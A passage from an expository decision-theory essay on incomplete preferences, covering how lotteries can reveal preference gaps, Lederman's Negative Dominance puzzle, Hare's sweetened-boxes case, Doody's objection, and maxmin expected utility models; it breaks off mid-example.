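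The coin does let the recruiter move her with a smaller bonus. Suppose he adds a bonus worth the same number of points on both functions, which she receives however the coin lands. She prefers the coin with the bonus to her job once the bonus reaches 4.5 points, because that brings the first score up to 10. (On Bewley's definition, it has to exceed 4.5.) Getting her to go straight to the archive would take 9 points. If the chance of going to the archive is q, the bonus has to be 9q, so one point would persuade her to accept a one in nine chance of moving. A tester who can offer only small bonuses could use this to estimate the size of a large gap, provided that the agent satisfies Independence.

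**D is worse than both.** If the library scored 0 on both functions, Nadia would leave it for either job, so she would have a reason to leave even without the coin. She also can't rank the coin as her best option, because she can't compare it with either job.

**D is a third outcome that she can't compare with either.** This is the only case in which she can prefer the coin to the default without preferring either job to it. Suppose she prefers the coin to the library, but the library is at least as good as the publisher. Then the publisher scores no higher than the library on any function. The coin's score is the average of the two jobs' scores and is never below the library's, so the archive must score at least as high as the library on every function. It must also score higher on at least one, because the coin does. Nadia would then prefer the archive to the library. The same argument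 works with the jobs swapped and with a biased coin.

### What the default test can show

Nadia refuses the publisher and refuses the archive, and then she agrees to the coin. To see what a tester may conclude, compare her with someone whose preferences are complete and who satisfies outcome dominance:

1. She doesn't prefer the publisher to the library. Since she has no gaps, the library is at least as good as the publisher.
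2. Likewise, the library is at least as good as the archive.
3. Both prizes of the coin are therefore at most as good as the library. By outcome dominance, so is the coin.
4. She has no preference for the coin over the library, so she refuses the coin too.

The argument doesn't use Independence or expected utility, so it also covers people with the preferences in Allais's example and people who follow Buchak's risk-weighted rule. It applies whether they like or dislike risk. A person who likes risk may give up a comfortable salary for a small chance of a fortune, but she would also give it up for the fortune itself.

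If Nadia refuses both jobs but prefers the coin to the library, either her preferences have gaps or she violates outcome dominance. The most likely reason for violating it is that she likes leaving things to chance, perhaps because it is exciting or spares her the blame. So preferring the lottery is evidence of incomparability only if the agent does not like leaving things to chance in itself.

The tester can make this explanation less likely by offering Nadia three separate choices: the publisher or the library, the archive or the library, and the coin or the library. She then never has to choose between the publisher and the archive. She may still want to be able to blame the coin if the new job goes badly, so the tester could also offer her tosses between things she ranks easily, to see whether she values the toss itself.

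Ties could also explain Nadia's choices. If the library, the publisher, the archive and the coin are all equally good to her, she may pick the library in the first two cases and the coin in the third for no particular reason. Charging a small fee for tossing the coin would test this. If her preferences are complete, the coin is at most as good as the library without the fee and worse with it, so she would choose the library. In the example with two functions, the coin scores half a point higher than the library on each, so she would still choose the coin if the fee lowered each score by less than half a point.

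If the coin doesn't move her, the tester learns almost nothing. She may have complete preferences and like the library best. She may have gaps, but with the library at 6 rather than 5, or with a third function that ranks the library above both jobs. Or perhaps the tester offered 60:40 when only odds close to even would have worked. With the library at 5, the probabilities that work cover only a ninth of the range from 0 to 1, so a tester who picked one at random would usually miss.

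She may also have considered the argument for the coin and rejected it. Under Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, an agent may prefer a lottery to the library only if she prefers one of the lottery's prizes to the library. An agent with gaps who follows this principle will refuse the coin whatever the odds.

### Bewley's rule of inertia

So far we have assumed that Nadia stays at the library when she can't compare it with an offer. Utility sets imply only that she has no preference, and someone without a preference might stay or take the offer.

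Bewley settles the matter by adding an *inertia assumption*, on which there is a status quo and the agent accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. He thinks inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it, since it would be equally rational to choose something incomparable to the status quo. He grants that inertia may sound "conservative and boring", but says it can simplify life because people who follow it change their plans less often. He also hoped it would help explain some puzzles in economics, such as rigid wages and the absence of many insurance markets.

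The rule affects the test when the library scores 5 on both functions. Without it, we assume only that Nadia never takes an option when she prefers the other one.

| Offer | Nadia's attitude | What she does under Bewley's rule | What she may do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher or library | Can't compare them | Stays | Stay or go |
| Archive or library | Can't compare them | Stays | Stay or go |
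| Fair coin or library | Prefers the coin | Goes | Go |

Without the rule, she might accept the publisher at once, and the tester would wrongly conclude that she preferred it. With the rule, she leaves if and only if she prefers the offer. Ties also can't mislead the tester, because she stays put when two options are equal.

Bewley himself says that choice behaviour can't distinguish indifference from incomparability. He says this while discussing the view that every choice expresses a preference. On that view, gaps in preference do seem to disappear, because someone who chooses x over y either will or won't accept a small bribe to switch, and either response counts as a preference. He still thinks his own theory makes testable predictions, which come largely from inertia.

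The agent needs some disposition to stay with the default when she has no preference, though it doesn't have to be exactly Bewley's rule. It also mustn't be too strong. If Nadia hates change so much that she wouldn't leave the library for an advantage of half a point, she will turn down a coin that is better on both functions, and the tester will miss the gap. Karni and Vierø find a more systematic link between gaps and inertia in a simple model of investment. By their measures, an investor with more incomplete preferences responds less to price changes, and her holdings are harder to predict.

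The tester also has to know what the status quo is. In one version of Bewley's assumption, it is whatever the agent was planning to do before the new alternative came up, and the alternative has to be a surprise. If Nadia had secretly decided to join the publisher next month, her status quo would be the publisher, even though she still works at the library. The recruiter would think he was asking her to give up the library for a coin toss, when he was asking her to give up the publisher.

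Bewley's theory differs from the example in that his agents have a single utility function and can rank lotteries with known chances. The gaps in their preferences come from unknown probabilities, which he represents by a set of probability distributions. One of the experiments he suggests would have people bet on the age of a stranger in a photograph. In a version with the same numbers as before, bet A pays $10 if the stranger is over forty and $1 otherwise, bet B pays $1 if the stranger is over forty and $10 otherwise, and the default is $5. Nadia values money in proportion to its amount, and she will say only that the chance of the stranger being over forty is between a third and two thirds.

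Each bet then has an expected value somewhere between $4 and $7, so she can't compare either with $5. But a fair coin toss between the bets has an expected value of $5.50 whatever the chance is, because any change in the chance raises one bet's expected value by exactly as much as it lowers the other's. Under Bewley's rule, she refuses each bet on its own but accepts the toss.

Here, however, an agent with no gaps in her preferences might do the same. Bewley contrasts his theory with one by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which preferences are complete and the agent values each option at its *lowest* expected value. Such an agent values each bet at $4, the default at $5 and the toss at $5.50, so she too refuses both bets and accepts the toss, though she has no liking for chance as such. The argument from outcome dominance is about prizes that are certain outcomes, which these bets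 are not, so this is not a counterexample to it. But it limits what the recruiter could learn from Nadia. If she is unsure how likely the publisher is to fail or the archive to lose its grant, she might accept his coin toss because it protects her against being wrong about either.

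## Whether it is rational to prefer a lottery when no prize is preferred

If Nadia has two utility functions, she can refuse the publisher and refuse the archive, yet prefer a coin toss between them to the library. These preferences may not be reasonable, because once the coin lands she will have one of the two jobs, and she prefers neither to the library. Lederman turned this worry into a puzzle about Mira, the collector of marbles and matchsticks, whose gains and losses are easier to count than Nadia's.

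### Mira's coin

Mira owns five marbles and five matchsticks. She is offered two trades, and she can't choose between either trade and keeping what she has. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to a trade would make her prefer it. But she still couldn't choose if the offer for two of her marbles rose from four matchsticks to five, and the same is true of a small improvement to the other trade. A coin toss would give her one trade or the other.

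| | Matchsticks | Marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +4 | −2 |
| Tails | −2 | +4 |

Lederman adds that, at least in these small numbers, Mira values each extra marble as much as the previous marble, and each extra matchstick as much as the previous matchstick. Mira is also neutral about risk.

Given her neutrality, the coin toss should be worth as much to her as a certain gain of one marble and one matchstick, which is its average outcome. She would gladly accept that gain, so she should prefer the toss to keeping what she has.

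But Mira will never receive the average. She will make one of two trades, and she prefers neither to staying as she is. If she doesn't care about coin tosses in themselves, it is hard to see what could explain a preference for this one. Lederman's principle of *Negative Dominance* generalizes this thought. It says that it is rational to prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize, so by this principle it is irrational for Mira to prefer the coin toss to staying as she is.

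At first Lederman thought that Negative Dominance was clearly the principle to keep. He thought that if Mira has no preference between keeping everything and making either trade, it would be bizarre for her choice to become obvious when she is instead offered a coin toss between the two trades.

He also argues that averaging marbles and matchsticks separately goes wrong because it ignores which gains come with which losses. A different coin, which gives Mira four marbles and four matchsticks on heads and takes two of each on tails, has the same averages as the original, a gain of one marble and one matchstick. But on heads it gives her something she plainly wants, whereas every gain from the original coin comes with a loss of the other kind.

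### The four-sided die

That diagnosis suggests a safer rule. If a gamble's prizes differ only in matchsticks, or only in marbles, there are no combinations to lose track of, and Mira can value the gamble at its average. Lederman regards this rule, *Unidimensional Expectations*, as close to a definition of valuing each item evenly and being neutral about risk. The rule doesn't apply to the coin, because the coin's prizes differ in both items.

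Together with Independence, however, the safer rule implies the same result about the coin. The derivation uses two games with a fair four-sided die.

| Roll | Die game | Improved die game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks |
| 2 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 3 | +4 marbles | +4 marbles |
| 4 | −4 marbles | −4 marbles, +4 matchsticks |

1. An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks averages out at zero, so Mira finds it exactly as good as what she has. The same is true of an even chance of winning or losing four marbles.
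2. By Independence, she should also find a coin toss between these two gambles exactly as good as what she has. The toss gives her a one in four chance of each result, which is the die game.
3. The improved game adds four marbles to roll 2 and four matchsticks to roll 4. These are pure gains, so she prefers the improved game to the die game, and therefore to what she has.
4. Now group the rolls of the improved game differently. Rolls 2 and 3 both bring four marbles and differ only in matchsticks, −4 or 0, which average −2. So Mira finds this pair exactly as good as giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. Rolls 1 and 4 both bring four matchsticks and cost 0 or 4 marbles, so she finds that pair exactly as good as giving up two marbles for four matchsticks.
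5. By Independence, she can replace each pair with the matching trade without changing the value of the game. The result is the original coin.

Mira should therefore prefer the coin to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance. She never has to say how many marbles a matchstick is worth. This derivation persuaded Lederman that the conflict was a real puzzle, because he had been ready to give up averaging across different goods but not Independence.

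### What the proof needs

In his formal paper, Lederman treats each outcome as a pair of numbers, one for each good. His simplest version assumes that Mira weakly prefers one bundle to another exactly when it contains at least as much of both goods. On that assumption, no number of marbles could make up for one lost matchstick. That is too strict even for Mira, who would give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles. But the proof needs only the much weaker assumption that both trades on the coin leave her unable to choose.

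The proof requires that the set of bundles Mira can't compare with her own not be *convex*. A set is convex if it contains the whole line between any two of its points. On a graph with matchsticks on one axis, marbles on the other, and Mira's current bundle at the origin, the two trades are the points (4, −2) and (−2, 4). She can't compare either with the origin, but she prefers the point halfway between them, (1, 1), to the origin, so the set is not convex. Lederman thinks this is natural for anyone with gaps of this kind in their preferences. It would be odd to have such gaps only about gaining matchsticks by giving up marbles, and never about the reverse.

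Suppose Mira accepts any trade that brings her at least three items for each one she gives up. The two trades on the coin offer two for one, so she can't decide whether to make either of them, and the proof works. If she accepted two for one, she would want both trades and the coin would raise no puzzle, but she might still be unable to decide whether to trade three items for four. Lederman says that his construction works whatever rates she accepts. This isn't quite right, because four equally likely rolls don't yield suitable trades for someone who accepts two for one.

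Using an eight-sided die repairs the proof. Three faces win Mira four matchsticks and one loses her twelve, and the other four faces do the same with marbles. She would need a bigger collection to cover these losses, but the average change is again zero for each item. If the face that loses twelve matchsticks also wins four marbles, and the face that loses twelve marbles also wins four matchsticks, then four faces win four marbles and lose an average of three matchsticks, while the other four win four matchsticks and lose an average of three marbles. Independence lets us treat this as a coin toss between trading three matchsticks for four marbles and trading three marbles for four matchsticks, which Mira must prefer to what she has.

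Lederman shows that the proof also works if she is cautious about risk rather than neutral, or if extra marbles matter less to her as she gets more of them. It requires only that she value each gamble over a single item as highly as some sure amount between its best and worst prizes, and each sure amount between two others as highly as some gamble over those two.

An agent can satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance if she never prefers a gamble that might leave her with less of something. Suppose Mira's utility set contains every function that never gives a lower number to a bundle with at least as much of both goods. One such function gives 1 to any bundle with at least as many marbles and matchsticks as she has now, and 0 to everything else. Keeping what she has then scores 1 and the coin flip scores 0, so she doesn't prefer the coin flip. But she also can't prefer a gamble with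 an even chance of winning a hundred matchsticks or losing one, because it scores only ½. The same is true of every gamble that might leave her with less of something, and few people would accept that restriction to save Negative Dominance.

### Manzini and Mariotti's stronger axiom

The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed a related axiom in 2008, called Vagueness Sure Thing. As Lederman states it, if one lottery is incomparable with a second, and a third is incomparable with a fourth, then any mixture of the first and third is incomparable with the same mixture of the second and fourth. The axiom implies the same thing about Mira's case as Negative Dominance does. Since each trade is incomparable with what she has, a toss between them is too.

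The axiom goes further in other cases, because it is enough that there is *some* way of pairing the prizes that leaves each pair incomparable. Take these two coins:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Better coin | −2 matchsticks, +4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −2 marbles |
| Worse coin | −2 matchsticks, +3 marbles | +3 matchsticks, −2 marbles |

The better coin adds a marble to the worse coin's prize for heads and a matchstick to its prize for tails, so Mira should surely prefer it. But she may be unable to compare the prize on either side of the better coin with the prize on the *opposite* side of the worse one. If so, Manzini and Mariotti's axiom implies that the coins are incomparable. Negative Dominance doesn't imply this, because she prefers some of the better coin's prizes to some of the worse coin's.

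Vagueness Sure Thing, together with other standard axioms, also implies that the lotteries an agent can't compare form a convex region. Lederman's results start from preferences where this region isn't convex, so the two approaches suit different kinds of gaps in preference.

### Keeping Independence

Anyone who keeps Independence can use the utility sets from the last section to calculate what Mira should do. Lederman grants that this is a considerable advantage, but he finds no explanation of why she is not permitted to stay put.

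Lederman restricts the official version of Negative Dominance to people who care about a gamble only because of their preferences about its prizes. Defenders of Independence can accept this version, but they must then deny that Mira can rationally be such a person. They must say that if she has gaps in her preferences and is neutral about risk, rationality requires her to value some feature of the whole gamble that none of its prizes has. Lederman calls this a "fetish", adapting a charge that Miriam Schoenfield made against a similar view.

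The fetish seems easier to defend if the facts about what is better for Mira are complete but vague, so that some exchange rate between marbles and matchsticks is correct but nothing settles which. If a matchstick is worth more than half a marble, she gains by giving two marbles for four matchsticks. If it is worth less than two marbles, she gains by the other trade. So at every rate, at least one trade is an improvement and the coin is worth taking. The coin is therefore definitely better for her, though neither trade is. Lederman finds it quite reasonable to care about what is definitely better. But this explanation doesn't help those who think some outcomes really are incomparable, as many defenders of gaps do.

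A rule inspired by the philosopher Isaac Levi offers another explanation. It permits Mira to choose an option only if that option is the best available on at least one acceptable way of weighing the goods. If she is offered a single trade, she may keep what she has, because on some weightings that is best. If she is offered both trades at once, she may not keep it, because on every weighting one of the trades is better. On this rule, it is no surprise that she prefers the coin toss, since the premise that she could choose any of the three options was false. Lederman doesn't believe the rule, because he can't see why keeping everything should be permissible against each trade separately but not against both. He may be right, but his argument from the three-way choice is persuasive only to someone who already shares that judgement.

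### Weakening Independence

Lederman also builds a theory for those who would rather keep Negative Dominance. In place of Independence it has two principles.

*Good Expectations* applies to a lottery if the agent can compare every two of its prizes, and makes the lottery worth exactly the average value of its prizes. It covers the coin flip that either gives Mira four of each or takes two of each from her, but not the original coin flip, because she can't compare the two trades.

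According to *Stochastic Dominance*, Mira should prefer one lottery to another if the first dominates the second. On the usual definition, this means that, for every outcome, the first gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Jeffrey Russell showed that this definition goes wrong when preferences have gaps. Suppose one lottery gives Mira a 70 per cent chance of two of each item and otherwise nothing, while another gives her equal chances of two matchsticks, two marbles or two of each. On the usual definition, the 70 per cent lottery dominates, even though it is the only one that could leave her with nothing. Lederman therefore uses a stricter test, on which one lottery dominates another only if their chances can be paired so that each prize in the first is at least as good as its partner in the second, and at least one is better.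 The 70 per cent lottery fails this test because every prize in the other lottery is better than nothing, so its 30 per cent chance of nothing has no suitable partner.

He proves that these principles are consistent with Negative Dominance in the simple case where Mira ranks bundles only when one has at least as much of both goods. The proof takes the smallest set of preferences that the principles require and checks that none of them breaks Negative Dominance. The important fact is that if Mira can compare all the prizes of a lottery, its average lies between the best prize and the worst. So if she prefers one such lottery to another because its average is better, then:

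- the best prize of the preferred lottery is at least as good as its average,
- that average is better than the other lottery's average, and
- the other average is at least as good as that lottery's worst prize.

The preferred lottery therefore has a prize that she prefers to some prize in the other lottery, as Negative Dominance requires. This remains true if the preferred lottery is improved, or the other worsened, by stochastic dominance.

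The theory's drawback is that Independence fails in a strange way. Mira finds the matchstick gamble and the marble gamble each exactly as good as what she has, but she doesn't find a toss between them exactly as good. She also can't replace the pairs of rolls in the improved die game with the trades they are worth. Blocking either step would save Negative Dominance, and Lederman would like a theory that blocks only one, but he doesn't know whether such a theory can be consistent with his other principles.

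Allais's example doesn't help explain these failures. People who defend the preferences in that example usually say that a rational person may be cautious about risk, but may also be neutral about it and so satisfy Independence. Mira is neutral by stipulation, and the theory still requires her to violate the axiom. Buchak's rule is also hard to apply here, because it depends on ranking the results from worst to best, and Mira can't rank the two trades.

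### Ruling out the gaps

These drawbacks all disappear if preferences must be complete, and one could take the puzzle as an argument that they must, though Lederman thinks it supports that conclusion only weakly. Suppose that gaining four marbles for two matchsticks is neither better nor worse for Mira than staying as she is, nor equally good, and that she knows this. If we told her that rationality requires a preference, she could fairly ask what to base it on.

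So the puzzle is strong evidence for complete preferences only if it is strong evidence that the facts about what is better are complete. Lederman doubts that too, because he distinguishes the value of outcomes from the value of gambles over them. Bundles of dollar bills are ordered simply, by how many bills they contain. Comparing the value of two casino bets is much harder, but that doesn't make anyone doubt the order of the bundles. Similarly, awkward facts about which gambles are better may be weak evidence about the value of lives or jobs.

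Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue more forcefully for completeness in *Share the Sugar*, using choices that affect more than one person. Suppose a certain artist's life and a certain banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist earns slightly more. A coin toss will determine which life each of two people has, and we can choose how it does so.

| | Different careers: heads | Different careers: tails | Same career: heads | Same career: tails |
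|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Artist | Banker | Artist with a raise | Banker |
| Second person | Banker | Artist | Artist | Banker |

For the second person the two lotteries offer identical chances. For the first, the same-career lottery is better, because it replaces an even chance of being an artist with an even chance of being a slightly richer one. A principle that Tarsney and colleagues call *Personal Good* then makes the same-career lottery better overall. (It requires that each person has the same chance of existing either way, which holds here.)

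The same-career lottery yields two artists or two bankers, while the other always yields one of each. If the two lives are incomparable, it seems that changing one person's life from one to the other makes the new outcome incomparable with the original, and a small raise shouldn't change that. So no result of the same-career lottery is better than any result of the other, and by Negative Dominance the same-career lottery isn't better either. If Personal Good and Negative Dominance are both true, and the assumptions about outcomes hold, no two lives can be incomparable.

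Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to populations. It applies if one of the two "lives" is never existing, which many philosophers consider incomparable with being alive. It also applies to trade-offs such as total welfare against equality.

The conflict needs weaker assumptions than Mira's puzzle because it doesn't require anyone to value anything at its average and doesn't rely on Independence. Someone committed to incomparable lives can still reject either Personal Good or Negative Dominance. Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good because it ignores whether people end up equal. According to Tarsney and colleagues, the philosopher Ralf Bader, who noticed the same puzzle independently, would reject it too. Tarsney and colleagues think it more natural to give up Negative Dominance. If what matters fundamentally is how each individual fares, the value of a whole outcome is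 only a summary, and it is less surprising that a lottery can be better for the people involved without any of its outcomes being better overall.

They also show that the two principles can conflict when every outcome has a definite rank. In their example, there is no upper limit on how many people might exist. The first lottery gives each person a two in three chance of a good life if she exists, yet bad lives are certain to outnumber good ones by exactly one. The opposite lottery gives each person only a one in three chance of a good life, yet good lives are certain to be in the majority. Personal Good favours the first lottery, but Negative Dominance forbids preferring it if outcomes are ranked by total welfare. At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions that don't involve gaps, which weakens the case for giving up gaps to save both.

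Even if concern for individuals justifies an exception to Negative Dominance, it doesn't explain why Mira should take her coin. Lederman points out that it matters how a gamble looks to each person it affects, but marbles and matchsticks have no interests.

### Two boxes and twenty dollars

Negative Dominance compares every prize of one lottery with every prize of another. A closely related puzzle, which Caspar Hare published in 2010, depends on which prizes go with which side of a coin. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, retells it with a skiing trip and a beach trip that you can't compare, even if one comes with an extra 20 dollars. Someone has tossed a fair coin to decide which trip's voucher goes in the larger of two closed boxes and which goes in the smaller, then added 20 dollars to the larger box.

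| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

Both boxes give an even chance of each holiday, and the larger one also includes 20 dollars. If only the prizes and their chances matter, you should take the larger box. The same conclusion follows in two steps. Without the 20 dollars, the boxes would offer the same chances of the same holidays, so you should value them equally. Adding 20 dollars to one of them, whichever way the coin falls, makes it better.

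But if the coin landed heads, the larger box contains skiing with 20 dollars and the regular box contains the beach, and you don't prefer the first to the second. If it landed tails, the larger box contains the beach with 20 dollars and the regular box contains skiing, and again you have no preference. So you know before opening either box that you don't prefer what is in the larger one to what is in the regular one. Bales and colleagues defend a principle on which you may therefore take either box. Schoenfield also defends such a principle, and objects that the opposing view requires choices that we know will bring no improvement in value.

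Bader replied in 2018 that the larger box stochastically dominates the regular one. Both boxes give a one-half chance of something at least as good as the skiing trip, and the same goes for the beach. The larger box also gives a one-half chance of something at least as good as skiing with 20 dollars, while the regular box gives no chance of that. This argument doesn't use expected value or assign numerical values to the prizes, so it can't be accused of an obsession with averages. It doesn't need Independence either. Tarsney and colleagues note that Buchak's risk-weighted theory and a version of weighted utility theory both satisfy Stochastic Dominance, so cautious agents can also accept the argument.

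Lederman has a further objection to deciding side by side. Suppose Mira must choose between these gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matchstick gamble | −4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks |
| Marble gamble | −2 marbles | +4 marbles |

Each gamble involves only one kind of item, so she can value it at its average payoff. The matchstick gamble is worth nothing and the marble gamble is worth one marble, so she should prefer the marble gamble. But however the coin lands, she may be unable to choose between the prizes, because she would be comparing marbles with matchsticks. The principle that permits her to take either box then also permits her to take the matchstick gamble. This is a serious objection to the principle, because it conflicts with an ordinary way of valuing even the simplest gambles.

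### Doody's objection

Judging options only by their prizes and chances has an awkward consequence as well. Suppose you can pay $2.50 for the larger box, which leaves you with a bonus of $17.50. Or you can pay nothing and let a six-sided die decide: on a 1 you get the regular box, and on anything else the larger one with its full 20 dollars. If the coin landed heads, the results are these (on tails, the holidays change places):

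| | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the larger box | Skiing + $17.50 | Skiing + $17.50 |
| Let the die decide | Beach | Skiing + $20 |

Whether you pay or roll, you have an even chance of each holiday. The average bonus is $17.50 if you pay and about $16.67 (five sixths of $20) if you roll. So if you value money in proportion to its amount and independently of the holidays, a theory that uses a utility set requires you to pay. Yet rolling is never worse, whatever the coin and the die show, and five times out of six it is better, because you get the same holiday and keep your $2.50. Doody finds it hard to see how rationality could forbid rolling.

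Doody derives the same requirement without assuming that only prizes and chances matter, so rejecting that assumption isn't enough to avoid the requirement. He uses a principle called *Orthogonal Equipoise*, which applies only if you can compare the two options' prizes in every state. Under this principle, you should be indifferent between the options if the possible gains from choosing each one over the other, weighted by their chances, are equal.

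The first part of his argument shows that two boxes without money in them are equally good. Imagine two buttons. The first gives you the skiing trip on heads if you press it and on tails if you don't, and nothing otherwise. The second gives you the beach trip on tails if you press it and on heads if you don't.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | Skiing | Beach |
| Press only the first | Skiing and beach | Nothing |
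| Press neither | Beach | Skiing |

You should be indifferent between pressing both and pressing only the first, because pressing both loses you the beach trip on heads and gains it on tails. You should also be indifferent between pressing only the first and pressing neither, because pressing the first loses you the skiing trip on one result of the coin toss and gains it on the other. Pressing both is therefore exactly as good as pressing neither, and we can conclude this without comparing skiing with the beach. Since pressing both gives you the prizes of one box and pressing neither gives you the prizes of the other, you must prefer whichever box has 20 dollars added to it.

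Doody then reaches the die in three steps:

1. Paying for the larger box, with $17.50 left over, is better than the regular box with $17. This is the original puzzle with $17 added to both boxes.
2. The regular box with $17 is better than the regular box with a five in six chance of $20.25, since that chance is worth only about $16.88.
3. The regular box with that chance of $20.25 is better than letting the die decide. The button argument shows that it would be exactly as good if the possible bonus were $20, and 25 cents more makes it better.

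So you must prefer paying to rolling. Doody thinks the most promising ways to avoid this are to accept that you must sometimes reject an option that is never worse and probably better, or to give up the transitivity of preference, which may expose you to a series of trades that leaves you poorer.

Stochastic Dominance alone doesn't require paying. Paying gives a better chance of a holiday with at least $17.50, but only the die offers a holiday with $20, so neither option dominates. Someone can therefore insist on taking the sweetened box without insisting on paying for it. But she would have to reject Orthogonal Equipoise or another principle in Doody's argument, and explain why a gamble over small sums stops being worth its average payout when the money comes with holidays she can't compare.

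### How the two puzzles come apart

An argument may settle Mira's coin or Hare's boxes without settling the other, although the two cases look alike. If we swap what the regular box contains on heads and on tails, its prospects stay the same, and the larger box then contains a better prize whichever way the coin lands. Swapping heads and tails on Mira's coin makes no important difference, because she prefers neither trade to what she has. Negative Dominance also does not apply to the boxes, since you do prefer skiing with 20 dollars to skiing without.

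| Position | The larger box | Mira's coin |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, with averages for single items | You must prefer it | She must prefer it |
| Stochastic Dominance with Negative Dominance | You must prefer it | She may not prefer it |
| Comparing the prizes on each side of the coin | You may take either box | She may keep what she has |

The middle position has the advantage of letting people take the free 20 dollars without obliging them to accept Mira's coin. Its weakness, as Lederman admits, is that nobody has yet explained why mixing gambles should change their value in the way his theory requires. The case against the coin is therefore incomplete but not refuted, because the rival view also lacks an explanation that would satisfy someone who thinks the two trades are truly incomparable.

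### Why exact ties cause no trouble

If the skiing trip and the beach trip are equally good, adding 20 dollars to one makes it better than the other. The larger box is then better whether the coin lands heads or tails, so comparing the prizes on each side gives the same answer as comparing the chances. In Doody's version, rolling a 1 now costs you $17.50 and brings nothing in return, so the die is sometimes the worse option.

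Mira's puzzle disappears too. Suppose she values a matchstick at half a marble. Giving up two marbles for four matchsticks then ties with what she has. The other trade gives her four marbles for two matchsticks, which is a net gain of three marbles. A coin flip between the trades is therefore worth one and a half marbles to her. She prefers the flip to what she has, but she also prefers one of its prizes, as Negative Dominance requires. If a matchstick is instead worth two marbles, the second trade is the tie and she prefers the first. No exchange rate makes both trades tie with what she has, because together they would leave her with two more of each item.

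Both trades can be exact ties only on less generous terms, such as one matchstick for one marble and one marble for one matchstick, when the two have equal value. A coin toss between those trades gives her no gain on average and, by outcome dominance, is exactly as good as what she has. For any agent whose preferences have no gaps, outcome dominance guarantees Negative Dominance, for the same reason that Nadia stayed at the library when her preferences were complete.

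## Agents who prefer the lottery to both of its prizes

Some people can rank every option they face and still violate outcome dominance, because they have a *taste for mixing*: they prefer a lottery over two options to either option. If Nadia is one of them, she may turn down the publisher, turn down the archive and accept the recruiter's coin toss, just as she did when she couldn't compare either job with the library. A tester who knows only those three answers may wrongly think that she has a gap in her preferences.

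### Scoring each option by its worst result

On Nadia's two utility functions, the publisher scores 10 and 1, the archive 1 and 10, and the library 5 on both. Suppose she no longer requires the functions to agree, and instead ranks each option by its lower score. The publisher and the archive then get 1 each, and the library gets 5. The coin gets 5.5, its average on both functions. This gives her a complete ranking, with the coin first, the library second, and the publisher and the archive tied for last.

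Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, found the conditions under which preferences over lotteries take this form. The value of a lottery p is

V(p) = the lowest value of E_p[u] for any u in U,

where U is the utility set and E_p[u] is p's average score on u, as before. Maccheroni's interpretation is that a conservative person is unclear how to value the outcomes, considers many expected utilities and acts on the worst.

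This rule breaches outcome dominance. Neither job is better than the publisher, so a lottery over the two shouldn't be either, but the coin beats the publisher by 5.5 to 1. It also beats the library, which Nadia prefers to both jobs. She doesn't need to enjoy gambling to rank the coin this highly, because the ranking comes from averaging each score over the two sides of the coin before taking the lower one. If she took each job's lower score first, she would average 1 and 1, and the coin would be worth 1.

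Averaging first makes sense if Nadia thinks one of the functions is already the right one and she doesn't know which. The coin then gives her an even chance of getting the job that scores higher on the right function. But if she expects to see the worst side of whatever job she gets, the coin doesn't protect her. Anyone who defends her choice must also explain why she should give up the library when she is certain to end up in a job she ranks below it.

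Her answers to the recruiter are the same whether she has a gap or scores by the worst result, as long as she starts at the library. They differ if she already works for the publisher.

| What Nadia has | What she can swap it for | With a gap, under Bewley's rule | Scoring by the worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Publisher | Stays | Stays |
| Library | Coin | Swaps | Swaps |
| Publisher | Library | Stays | Swaps |
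| Publisher | Coin | Stays | Swaps |

The recruiter can also learn from the terms on which she would swap the publisher for the coin. If she has a gap, she won't swap unless he adds a bonus of 4.5 points on both functions. If she scores by the worst result, she would give up anything less than 4.5 points to swap.

Sweetening also distinguishes the two cases. If Nadia scores each option by its worst result, a bonus of one point on both functions raises the publisher's score from 1 to 2, and she now prefers it to the archive. If she had a gap instead, the bonus would have to be nine points. She still prefers the coin to going straight to the publisher, because the bonus also raises the coin's score, from 5.5 to 6.

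Finally, she has favourite odds, and they need not be even. Suppose the archive scores 7 instead of 10 on the second function. Each job's lower score is still 1, so the jobs still tie. If p is the chance of the publisher, the lottery scores 1 + 9p on the first function and 7 − 6p on the second. The lower score is highest when p is 40 per cent, at 4.6, whereas a fair coin scores only 4. An agent with a gap may accept a range of odds, but she can't compare the lotteries in that range with one another, since a higher chance of the publisher raises the score on one function and lowers it on the other.

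### Caution about money

The worst-score rule compares points on one function with points on the other. Multiplying every number on the second function by 100 raises the publisher's lower score to 10 but leaves the coin's at 5.5, so Nadia would rather have the publisher. The same change made no difference when she required both functions to agree.

*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) avoids this problem for lotteries over money by converting every score into dollars. The *certainty equivalent* of a lottery is the sure sum that is exactly as good as the lottery. Under a utility function v, a lottery p has the certainty equivalent c(p, v) = v⁻¹(E_p[v]). The agent values p at the lowest c(p, v) across all v in her utility set. In the paper's example, someone thinks an even chance of $0 or $10,000 could be worth between $3,500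 and $4,500 to her. Because she is cautious, she will pay at most $3,500 for it.

Caution makes no difference to sure sums, because $15 for certain is worth $15 on every function. This agent also never wants to mix two sure sums. A toss between $10 and $20 is worth less than $20 on every function, and a toss between $20 and $20 is the same as $20. Outcome dominance therefore holds when the prizes are sums of money. It failed for the jobs because Nadia's functions ranked them in opposite orders, which can't happen if all the functions agree that more money is better.

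An agent can again prefer a lottery to both of its prizes when the prizes are themselves gambles. Suppose the first gamble gives Nadia a five in six chance of $20 and otherwise nothing, while the second gives her a one in three chance of $30 and otherwise $10. On one of her utility functions, each dollar up to $10 counts double, perhaps because she worries about ending up with almost nothing. On the other, each dollar up to $20 counts double.

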